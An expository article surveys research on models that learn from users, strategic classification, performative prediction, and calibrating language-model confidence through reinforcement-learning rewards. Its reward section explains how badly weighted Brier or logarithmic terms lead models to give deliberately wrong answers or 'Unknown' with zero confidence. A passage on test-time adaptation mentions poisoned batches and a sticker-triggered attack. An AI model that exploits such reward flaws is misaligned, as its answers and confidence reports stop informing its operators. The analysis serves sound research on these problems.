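Honest users can do as much damage as adversarial ones when a model learns from them repeatedly. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave a small language model 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop and trained it each night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. Every version learned the same way but used a different judge of success. The table shows average scores out of 100 on separate test tasks, taken from several experiments.

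| Judge of success | Day 14 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 61 after a year |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23 | 5 after a year |
| A separate classifier that waits for a clear verdict from the user | 45 | 0 to 22 after 60 days |
| None (no learning) | 14 | not tested |

A model that judged itself without seeing the user's reaction reached 55 by day 7, then fell to 27 by day 14. Anyone who tested it for only a week would have thought it was succeeding.

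The main problem was that users politely thanked the model for failed attempts. An earlier version of the separate classifier counted warm thanks as approval. Three of the five models trained with it each learned from between one and three such failures on the first night, fell to a score of 3 or less the next day, and never recovered. The stricter classifier usually avoided this, but it accepted so few lessons that even the good models trained with it gradually got worse. In a separate customer-service test, where customers couldn't see whether the task had been done, 80% of what the model learned came from failures that customers had thanked it for.

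The users were simulated and the models were very small, and Kongsilp leaves open whether larger models would judge themselves better. Most of what the shopping model learned was just to complete a purchase. Still, the larger the share of failures among the lessons, the lower the final score tended to be (rank correlation −0.81), which suggests that a few reliable labels help more than many doubtful ones.

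### Slower updates

An operator can delay each update while people check a random sample of users' ratings. A sample of 50 will miss every malicious rating only 0.5% of the time if 10% of the ratings are malicious, but 95% of the time if 0.1% are. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise any malicious rating they see.

Delaying the release leaves time to test the new version on a fixed set of labelled cases. Even a small set would have caught the overnight collapses in Kongsilp's experiment. The operator needs to compare each version with the original as well as with the previous day's to catch a gradual decline. But a delay helps only if the tests measure the right thing, which OpenAI's tests did not.

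Rollback limits how long the damage lasts if someone notices it. OpenAI noticed within days because the change affected ordinary conversations. An attack that affects only images with a certain sticker could continue much longer. In test-time adaptation, restoring the original parameters after every batch stops poison from accumulating, but it does not protect other users whose inputs are in the same batch.

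OpenAI's changes combine these approaches. The company now treats behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when its metrics look good, and it planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

### When adapting beats standing still

Koziak and Guo's results let us compare Tent directly with a fixed model. The figures are accuracies averaged over each dataset's four parts. One dataset, VLCS, consists of photos from four collections. The attack alters every image.

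| Dataset | Fixed model | Tent | Fixed model, attacked | Tent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.1% | 85.3% | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| VLCS | 75.3% | 72.2% | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| OfficeHome | 62.6% | 63.2% | 7.3% | 9.5% |

On PACS, Tent raises accuracy by about 5 percentage points without an attack and lowers it by about 10 under attack. If every batch were either clean or fully attacked, Tent would improve average accuracy as long as attackers controlled fewer than about 35% of batches. That calculation ignores any lasting effect on later batches and treats all errors as equally harmful, which is unrealistic for a targeted attack. On VLCS, adapting lowered accuracy even without an attacker. Accuracy fell most, from 95.3% to 87.6%, on the photos where the fixed model already did best.

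Test-time adaptation is most promising when something like fog changes all the inputs in a similar way and the fixed model is clearly performing poorly. The batch should also contain a normal mix of cases. If a camera films nothing but stop signs for a minute, recalculating the mean removes some of the shared features that the model uses to recognise them.

Under concept shift, it is better not to adapt the model to users' inputs. After the shop cut its return period, Tent would only have made the shop's model more confident in the old answers.

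Where adaptation helps, it is safest to adapt separately for each user or input. Wu and colleagues note that adapting to one input at a time avoids the risk of poisoned batches, but usually performs worse than adapting to the whole batch. That loss of accuracy is probably worth accepting for a service open to strangers.

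## What happens when users change their behaviour to suit the model?

Users can still change their behaviour to suit a model after it is frozen, even though they can no longer change the model itself. When loan applicants pay off a credit card to get a better score, a lender's model is scoring people who no longer resemble those in its training data. The effect on calibration depends on whether the applicants' chance of repaying has also changed.

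### Gaming and improvement

Gaming changes a person's features but not the outcome that the model predicts, while improvement changes both. Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts that 5% of 100 applicants with low balances will default, and 20% of 100 with high balances. Then 50 typical high-balance applicants pay off their cards, so 150 people have low balances.

| What the 50 applicants do | Defaults among the 150 | Observed rate | Model's estimate |
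|---|---|---|---|
| Pay off the card for a week | 15 | 10% | 5% |
| Pay it off for good, which cuts their risk to 12% | 11 | 7.3% | 5% |
| Pay it off for good, which cuts their risk to 5% | 7.5 | 5% | 5% |

The first row is gaming, which causes concept shift because the same balance now goes with a higher risk. The last row is full improvement, which causes only covariate shift and leaves the model calibrated. The middle row could occur if high balances were partly a sign of something else, such as an unstable income.

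The lender could restore calibration in the first row by raising its estimate from 5% to 10%. But the model would then be less informative, and people who had always kept low balances would pay for the risk of those who had hidden their debts.

Gaming may be most common where it is most likely to change the decision. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can choose between easy manipulation that might fail and harder improvement that works. In every equilibrium of the model, people close to the decision threshold choose manipulation.

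Improvement can also be temporary. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) cites a study of car insurers that monitor drivers for a limited period to set their prices. The drivers changed their behaviour while they were monitored, which made the insurers' predictions worse.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming by users as a two-move interaction. First, an institution publishes a rule $f$ that gives $+1$ for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection. Each person then changes their features from $x$ to whatever $x'$ maximises $f(x') - c(x,x')$, where $c$ is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person changes only if the cost of the change needed for acceptance is less than 2.

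Their opening example is a school that admits students by the number of books in their home, which predicts success but is easy for parents to change. Suppose the students who would do well are those with more than 100 books, a book costs 0.04, and a family will buy books only if it needs fewer than 50 to qualify. If the school requires 100 books, every family with more than 50 will qualify. If it requires 150, only families that already had more than 100 will, so the school admits the right students again. However, many of those families have to buy books they don't need.

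Hardt and colleagues show how to learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently when costs are separable, which roughly means that each set of features has its own cost and changing from one set to another costs the difference. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method outperformed a standard classifier after only a little gaming, even with a rough estimate of the spammers' costs.

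Many decisions reward a higher score gradually, for example with a lower interest rate. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, consider a person who faces a linear score with weights $\theta$ and maximises

$$\theta^\top x' - c\,\|x'-x\|^2.$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $\theta - 2c(x'-x) = 0$, so the best response is

$$x' = x + \frac{\theta}{2c}.$$

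Everyone's score then rises by the same amount, $\|\theta\|^2/(2c)$. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of repaying and the rise is 1, someone whose true probability of repaying is 0.80 appears to have a probability of 0.92. The ranking stays the same, and the lender could correct every score with the constant term in Platt scaling. This correction no longer works if some people can manipulate their features more easily than others, because those people will score higher than others who are equally likely to repay.

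### Models that shape their own data

People can also change a model's data without trying to influence it. If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, it may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, cover both cases by letting the data distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depend on the deployed model $\theta$. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

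$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Retraining a stable model on data collected while it is in use leaves the model unchanged. Suppose that when the bank predicts a default rate of $\theta$, the actual rate is $0.10 + 0.5\theta$. If the bank first predicts 0.10, it observes a rate of 0.15. It retrains the model to predict 0.15 and observes 0.175, then 0.1875, and so on towards 0.20, where the predicted and actual rates are equal.

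Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model, $\beta$ is the fastest that the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is 0.5 in the bank example. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that standard convergence results still require the data's response to the model to be weak relative to the loss's curvature.

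If users respond too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that could describe traffic on a road. When an app puts the chance of a jam below 50%, everyone takes the road and it jams. Otherwise, everyone avoids the road and it stays clear. An app that retrains on the latest outcome will alternate forever between predicting a 0% and a 100% chance of a jam.

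Stability is also a limited goal. Suppose forecasts of a bank's collapse are self-fulfilling, so that a forecast of probability $p$ makes the bank collapse with probability $p$. Every forecast is then calibrated and stable, but a forecast of 50% has the worst possible expected Brier score, 0.25, while a forecast of 0% is always right and saves the bank.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that this problem is general. If predictions affect outcomes but not features, a forecaster can always find multicalibrated predictions, however strongly or abruptly outcomes respond. The proof converts the sequential methods for adversarial outcomes into a single randomised predictor. But these predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

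Sometimes the operator doesn't want calibration. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict which students may not graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, more of these students graduate than the model predicted, so the model looks miscalibrated even though the district has achieved its aim.

### The threshold at L = 1

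Mahrous and Di Pietro ask when prediction sets can keep their coverage at the stable model. They measure the strength of the population's response by a number $L$ for which

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathcal{D}(f), \mathcal{D}(g)\big) \le L \, d(f,g)$$

for all models $f$ and $g$. Here TV is the total variation distance, which limits how much coverage can differ between two distributions, and $d$ is the distance between the models.

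Their lending example shows what affects $L$. A bank lends to everyone with a credit score of at least $\theta$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving a loan changes a person's probability of default by $\lambda$, and the density of applicants is at most $B$ at any score. Moving the threshold from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ changes the decision for at most a share $B|\theta-\theta'|$ of applicants, and changes each one's default probability by $\lambda$. The distribution therefore moves by at most $\lambda B|\theta-\theta'|$ in total variation distance, so $L = \lambda B$. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and $B = 4$, then $L = 0.4$, and raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 affects at most 20% of applicants and moves the distribution by at most 0.02.

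If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both 90% coverage at the stable model and sets that sometimes exclude an answer. The proof uses two environments in which everyone has the same features and the model predicts only a default rate, $\theta$. The actual rate is slightly higher in one environment, at $\theta + e$ but capped at $1-e$, and slightly lower in the other, at $\theta - e$ but never below $e$.

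Suppose $e = 0.001$. A prediction of 0.30 leads to an actual rate of 0.301 in the first environment and 0.299 in the second. Retraining pushes the prediction up to 0.999 in the first and down to 0.001 in the second. At the stable model, the only informative set with 90% coverage is "default" in the first environment and "repay" in the second, so the bank must know which environment it is in to choose the right one. But however many observations $n$ the bank has, an $e$ of order $1/n$ can be too small for it to tell the two environments apart reliably, and then the only safe set contains both answers.

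This is consistent with Perdomo's result, because a forecaster can keep probabilities calibrated by making them uninformative, but a useful prediction set has to exclude some outcomes.

The impossibility result also describes a worst case, and it applies to a stable model that the bank may never reach. Going from 0.30 to 0.999 in steps of 0.001 takes about 700 retrainings, or 58 years at one a month. If the bank stops retraining and collects new labelled cases under its current model, split conformal prediction gives the usual coverage guarantee for any $L$, as long as people keep responding to that model in the same way.

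When $L$ is below 1, coverage at the stable model is possible, but feedback magnifies errors. If the actual default rate is $a + L\theta$ when the bank predicts $\theta$, the stable prediction is $a/(1-L)$. With $L = 0.9$, raising $a$ from 0.02 to 0.03 raises the stable rate from 20% to 30%. To estimate the stable rate to a given precision, the bank must therefore estimate $a$ ten times more precisely, which takes 100 times as much data. In general, the data needed grow by a factor of $1/(1-L)^2$. Without assumptions about the curvature of the loss, the best method Mahrous and Di Pietro offer needs up to $1/(1-L)^3$ times as much data.

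| $L$ | Growth in data needed | Growth without the curvature assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 0.7 | 11 times | 37 times |
| 0.9 | 100 times | 1,000 times |

These factors ignore constants and logarithms. In simulations with $L$ up to 0.7, the sample needed to come within 2 percentage points of the target coverage was roughly $107/(1-L)^2 + 97$. By that formula, raising $L$ from 0 (no feedback) to 0.7 multiplies the sample by about 6, which is less than $1/(1-L)^2$ alone would give, because the 97 does not depend on $L$.

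Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran an experiment with real credit records and simulated manipulation. They calibrated ordinary split conformal prediction on records from before the manipulation, and its coverage fell well below the 90% target as the manipulation grew stronger. Their method retrains repeatedly, averages the later models and calibrates on new data. Its coverage stayed close to 90%, but its prediction intervals became much wider. The comparison gave their method an advantage because the ordinary one received no new data. New calibration data alone might have recovered much of the lost coverage.

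An operator would also struggle to estimate $L$. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest using pilot deployments, but small errors matter near the threshold because the data requirement is 100 times larger when $L$ is 0.90 and 400 times larger when it is 0.95. $L$ also depends on how the operator measures the distance between models. If the bank put its scores on a scale from 0 to 100, $\lambda B$ would be 100 times smaller even though nothing about the applicants had changed. In the impossibility proof, the model is itself a probability, which fixes the scale.

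Finally, the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. In practice, people need time to learn how to game a model, so a short pilot could underestimate $L$.

### How people really respond

Researchers who study strategic classification usually assume that people know the rule and respond rationally. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) found evidence in user studies that people misjudge how much each feature matters, so they put too much effort into some and too little into others. These mistakes can leave the institution better or worse off than if everyone were rational.

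*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) describes two ways in which a rule designed for rational people can fail. Over-defence guards against manipulation that never happens. If no family buys extra books, the school that raised its requirement to 150 will reject every good student with between 100 and 150 books. Under-defence occurs when people manipulate more than expected, as when a family with 80 books buys 70 more even though the cost exceeds the benefit.

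They tested this with simulated people who follow prospect theory, meaning they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and treat small chances as larger than they are. The table shows accuracy on credit data.

| Classifier designed for | Rational applicants | Non-rational applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Rational applicants | 76.1% | 69.5% |
| Applicants who follow prospect theory | 77.0% | 82.4% |

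The 6.6-point drop in the first row shows that a wrong assumption about behaviour can noticeably hurt performance. The 82.4% is weaker evidence for the new classifier, because the classifier's design uses the same theory as the simulation. Real applicants might behave differently from both models.

### What can be learned before launch

An operator who knows how people will respond to a model can prepare without retraining it repeatedly. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, October 2025) studies yes-or-no predictions that change the probability of the outcome linearly. If $p$ is the original probability of "yes", it becomes $a_1p + a_2$ after a prediction of "yes" and $a_3p + a_4$ after a prediction of "no".

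Suppose that when a traffic app predicts that a road will be busy, the probability of heavy traffic halves, from $p$ to $0.5p$. When it predicts that the road will be clear, more drivers take it and the probability rises to $0.7p + 0.3$. The "busy" prediction is then right with probability $0.5p$ and the "clear" prediction with probability $0.7(1-p)$. To be right as often as possible, the app should predict heavy traffic only when $p$ exceeds about 0.58, instead of the usual 0.5.

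The same calculation lets the operator use pre-launch data to estimate any classifier's error rate after launch. Kirev and colleagues prove that any class of rules that is learnable in the ordinary sense stays learnable under these linear shifts. The result also holds when the operator knows the four numbers only approximately, and for some shifts that also change the features. If the response can be arbitrary, learning from pre-launch data alone is impossible.

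Users can respond strongly to the model here, as long as the operator knows the form of their response. Retraining requires less knowledge, but it is guaranteed to converge only if the response is weak.

### Comparing the remedies

Keeping the rule secret is the simplest defence, but Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution". Details can leak, outsiders can learn the rule from its decisions, and regulation sometimes requires transparency. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), users who don't know the rule estimate it from whatever data they can find. An insurer that gives instant quotes online makes this easy, since anyone can change one answer and see how the price changes. Secrecy also doesn't prevent effects that require no knowledge of the rule, such as a high interest rate causing a default.

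Features that are hard to fake protect a model for longer. In the best-response formula, manipulating a feature with weight $\theta$ and manipulation cost $c$ raises the score by $\theta^2/(2c)$. Doubling the cost halves this rise, and halving the weight cuts it to a quarter. For a spam filter, a link to a malicious site is a good feature because a spammer who removes it defeats the purpose of the message. The drawback of giving less weight to features that are easy to fake is that they may be good predictors among people who don't manipulate them. Manipulation costs can also differ between people, so a rule that is expensive to game may favour the rich.

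Changing a causal feature also changes the outcome. Kühne and colleagues compare a car's safety features, which affect the chance of an insurance claim, with its colour, which may only be correlated with claims. If the insurer uses only the causes of claims, drivers can lower their premiums only by changing those causes. These changes produce covariate shift, and a model that gives the true probability for every combination of causes stays calibrated.

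The insurer can also keep some features that aren't causes. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of user goal, a carefully chosen larger set of features predicts at least as well as the causes alone. The set can include consequences of the outcome that users can't manipulate. For example, a model predicting infection might use a blood test but not symptoms reported by the patient. The main difficulty is knowing which features are causes and which people can change. Even causal features don't help if the decision itself changes the outcome.

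Retraining can handle that case even if the operator doesn't know why the data changed, but it needs true outcomes from every round. If a lender waits a year for repayments and $L$ is 0.5, as in the bank example, five years of retraining reduce the distance to the stable prediction by a factor of 32. If $L$ is 0.9, the same reduction takes about 33 years.

An operator can also weaken users' response to the model. Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend this when $L$ is 1 or more, because no amount of data can then guarantee useful prediction sets. It also reduces the data needed when $L$ is below 1. For example, a bank could offer smaller loans to applicants near the threshold, so that a small difference in score has less effect on their finances. If this halved $\lambda$, $L$ would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and the data needed would drop from 100 times the ordinary amount to about 3 times.

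## Can a language model's stated confidence be trusted on new tasks and under pressure from users?

A language model's stated confidence is usually too high on hard tasks. Training can make it accurate on familiar tasks, but much of the error returns on unfamiliar ones. Chatbot users can also distort it by arguing with the model, whereas users of a lender's model can change only the features it sees. One persuasive message can raise the expected calibration error (ECE) by 10 to 20 percentage points.

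### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. For a longer answer, software can average the probabilities of the tokens. These probabilities measure how likely the model was to write those words, which is not quite the same as how likely the words are to be true.

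The difference grows when a model reasons before it answers. Once it has written "so it must be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, however shaky the reasoning was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) measured this in a reasoning model that was right 63% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) of its token probabilities was 0.36, about what it would be if the model were nearly 100% sure of every answer.

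Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is simpler. This works with any chatbot, even one whose token probabilities are private, but the numbers are coarse because models, like people, tend to round to the nearest 5%. A variant is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true" as the confidence.

An operator can also ask the model the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers are "Lisbon", the confidence in Lisbon is 0.7. This costs ten times as much as asking once, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

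### Hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how confident they were in their answers to six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

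Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test that varies only the difficulty. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at which they will die and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance for every guess. With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

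Between these two cases, the true chance rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46, a little over half as much as it should have. A straight line through the two results suggests that confidence matches the true chance at about 66%. The models are overconfident on questions harder than that and underconfident on easier ones. An operator who recalibrated such a model on easy questions would raise its confidence and worsen its overconfidence on hard ones.

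Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of difficulty, so it doesn't fall far enough on hard questions or rise far enough on easy ones.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the life expectancy test than ordinary chat models. Their average expected calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, and their confidence closely matched the true probability (a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48). All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

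### Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam

Newer models are better calibrated on very hard questions, but still far from well calibrated. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions, and models must state their confidence in each answer. When the exam came out, every model tested scored below 10% and had a calibration error above 80%. On Scale Labs' current *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the most accurate model gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39%. The second most accurate gets 46.5% right with a calibration error of 20%, the lowest error on the list.

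(This calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. It gives large gaps extra weight, so it is at least as high as the ECE for the same bins.)

Accuracy explains only part of the improvement. Published calibration errors range from 20% to 57% among models that get more than 30% right. Two models with similar accuracies, 21.6% and 20.3%, have calibration errors of 72% and 34%. The rest of the improvement must come from how developers train or prompt the models.

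The exam also exaggerates how overconfident some models are in general, because its organisers kept only questions that had stumped several leading models of the time. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, and 100 are wrong. On an exam made of only those 100 questions, the model would be 90% confident and always wrong. Models released later are less affected because they weren't used to select the questions, but the questions are still much harder than those most users ask.

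*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models in November 2026 on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into families of four closely related variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant.

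The exam shows a limit of calibration, although it doesn't measure confidence. A model that always solves the same 97% of tasks and always fails the rest has the same single-try accuracy as one that solves each task 97% of the time, and a stated confidence of 97% is calibrated for both. But the first model gets four tries in a row right on 97% of tasks, and the second on only $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$. An operator who plans to run a task thousands of times needs to know which kind of model they have.

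The top five models are closer to the second kind, since they solved every family when given several tries. Asking again and comparing the answers should catch many of their mistakes. This may work less well for images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on images than on text.

### Why rewarding correct answers teaches guessing

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" earns 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so training favors guessing over admitting uncertainty. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

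One remedy is to charge for mistakes. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a scheme by Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

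which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer and one that is 60% likely should abstain.

### Adding a Brier term

That scheme teaches a model when to answer, but only for a threshold chosen in advance. Damani and colleagues instead have the model state a confidence $q$ with every answer and subtract the Brier score of that confidence from the reward for correctness. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

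$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected Brier score is $(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - p(1-p) - (p-q)^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

Honesty is optimal because the last term disappears only when the model's stated confidence, $q$, equals its chance of being right, $p$. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. For example, if its best answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and its second best has a 0.2 chance, $p^2$ is 0.49 for the best answer and 0.04 for the second best.

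| Answer | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Best | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Second best | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is important because a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has a perfect Brier score. It loses here only because the reward for correctness is large enough.

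This reward is closely related to the scheme with a penalty for mistakes. Imagine many quizzes with different thresholds $t$, where the model answers in every quiz whose threshold is below its stated confidence $q$. If thresholds near 0 are more common than thresholds near 1, with density $2(1-t)$, a correct answer earns an average of

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2,$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2.$$

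Tan and colleagues prove that other densities also give rewards under which a model gains nothing by deliberately answering wrongly. Some of these rewards penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and in their tests these generally produced less confident models. A developer who expects harder tasks after launch might prefer one of them.

### Rewards that favour a wrong answer

Small changes to the formula can ruin it. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes

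$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. On such a question the model does better to write nonsense with a confidence of 0. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, the same happens below about 0.65. If the reward consists of the Brier score alone, nonsense is at least as good as any honest answer.

In July 2026 Tan and colleagues trained small models with each of these rewards to see whether this would happen in practice. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on questions about a set of documents, some of which the researchers had removed. The hard questions are those with the most relevant material missing.

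| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with a Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with a double Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with a logarithmic term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the double Brier term, the model lost the largest share of its correct answers on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, models with faulty rewards might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which made them perfectly calibrated on those questions but useless.

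An operator might be happy for a model to say "Unknown" when it would probably be wrong, but training can take this too far. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the double Brier term reduced accuracy to zero even on the easy problems, over half of which the same model could solve when trained for correctness alone. On another mathematics set, it had almost no effect on accuracy, even though the model got only a third of the hard problems right. The formula shows when a model has an incentive to answer wrongly, but models don't always learn to do so in training.

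The logarithmic penalty can be made safe by lowering its weight. Accuracy stayed normal when the weight was about 0.19 instead of 1. At that weight, the incentive remains only for confidences below about 0.5%, which a developer can rule out by limiting the range of confidences allowed.

### Does trained confidence carry over to new tasks?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

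| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness with a Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term removed nearly all of the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy, and about half on unfamiliar ones. It also made the confidence scores more informative on unfamiliar questions, raising their AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68.

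An ECE of 0.21 is still poor. The model's Brier score on the unfamiliar tasks was also 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 56%. When it gave different answers to the same question on different tries, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1, although the probabilities of mutually exclusive answers can't total more than 1. An operator can check for this without knowing the correct answers.

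The improvement in calibration came mostly from the Brier term in the reward, rather than from the model learning to discuss its doubts before stating its confidence. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to discuss its doubts, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped the discussion.

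A separate classifier that judged the answers did nearly as well on HotpotQA (ECE 0.07) and slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks (ECE 0.24). It requires running a second large model, but a company could add it without retraining the chatbot.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the test with three models trained on mathematics. With the Brier term, their ECEs on unfamiliar tasks were 0.20, 0.22 and 0.28. These are close to the original result, so a calibration error of 0.2 or more on unfamiliar tasks is probably typical of the method, at least for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

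In their own version, the model also states a confidence $r$ in its reasoning. The penalty is proportional to $(q-r)^2$ if the answer is right and to $r^2$ if it is wrong. The aim is for flaws in the reasoning to lower confidence in the answer. This version brought the three figures down to 0.16, 0.17 and 0.19.

I suspect that some of the gain has a simpler cause. If both penalties have the same weight $\lambda$, the best choice of $r$ is $pq$, and the two penalties then cost $\lambda p(1-p)q^2$ on average. The best stated confidence is no longer $p$ but

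$$q = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)},$$

which is always a little lower. A reward that favours slight underconfidence will look good on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident, whether or not the model has learned anything about its reasoning.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, for example by searching the web or running commands. Its operator would like to know early whether it will succeed, to avoid paying for more steps of an attempt that will fail.

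In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (August 2026) had five open models answer questions that required long searches and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts went on to succeed. At the end, the average confidence had fallen to 65%.

The ECE was 0.46 halfway and 0.34 at the end. Both times, it equaled the amount by which average confidence exceeded the success rate, which can happen only if the agents were overconfident at essentially every level of confidence.

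Recalibration could correct the average confidence, but halfway through an attempt, stated confidence also ranked successes and failures poorly. Its AUROC was about 0.60 at that point and 0.85 at the end. Suppose an operator treats any confidence below 0.9 as a warning of failure. Averaged over all the models and tests, this rule caught 96% of failures at the halfway point, but only 64% of its warnings were correct, close to the 62% of all attempts that failed. At the end, the rule caught 76% of failures, and 88% of its warnings were correct.

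Li and colleagues think the early numbers fail because agents keep changing their approach. On one test, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of attempts, and the average was 8.5 changes. An agent's confidence in an approach it will soon abandon is a poor guide to its final answer. The same measure worked better halfway through programming tasks, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. Agents changed approach less often on these tasks, perhaps because their earlier commands had already changed the files they were working on.

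For long searches, the advice is to let the agent finish and restart it if its final confidence is low. Across two models and three tests, this gave higher accuracy for the same number of steps than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped.

The forecasts models make before starting a task are also too high. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), three models read descriptions of programming tasks and estimated their chances of success. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. For one task, both GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. An operator could not have used those forecasts to choose between the two models.

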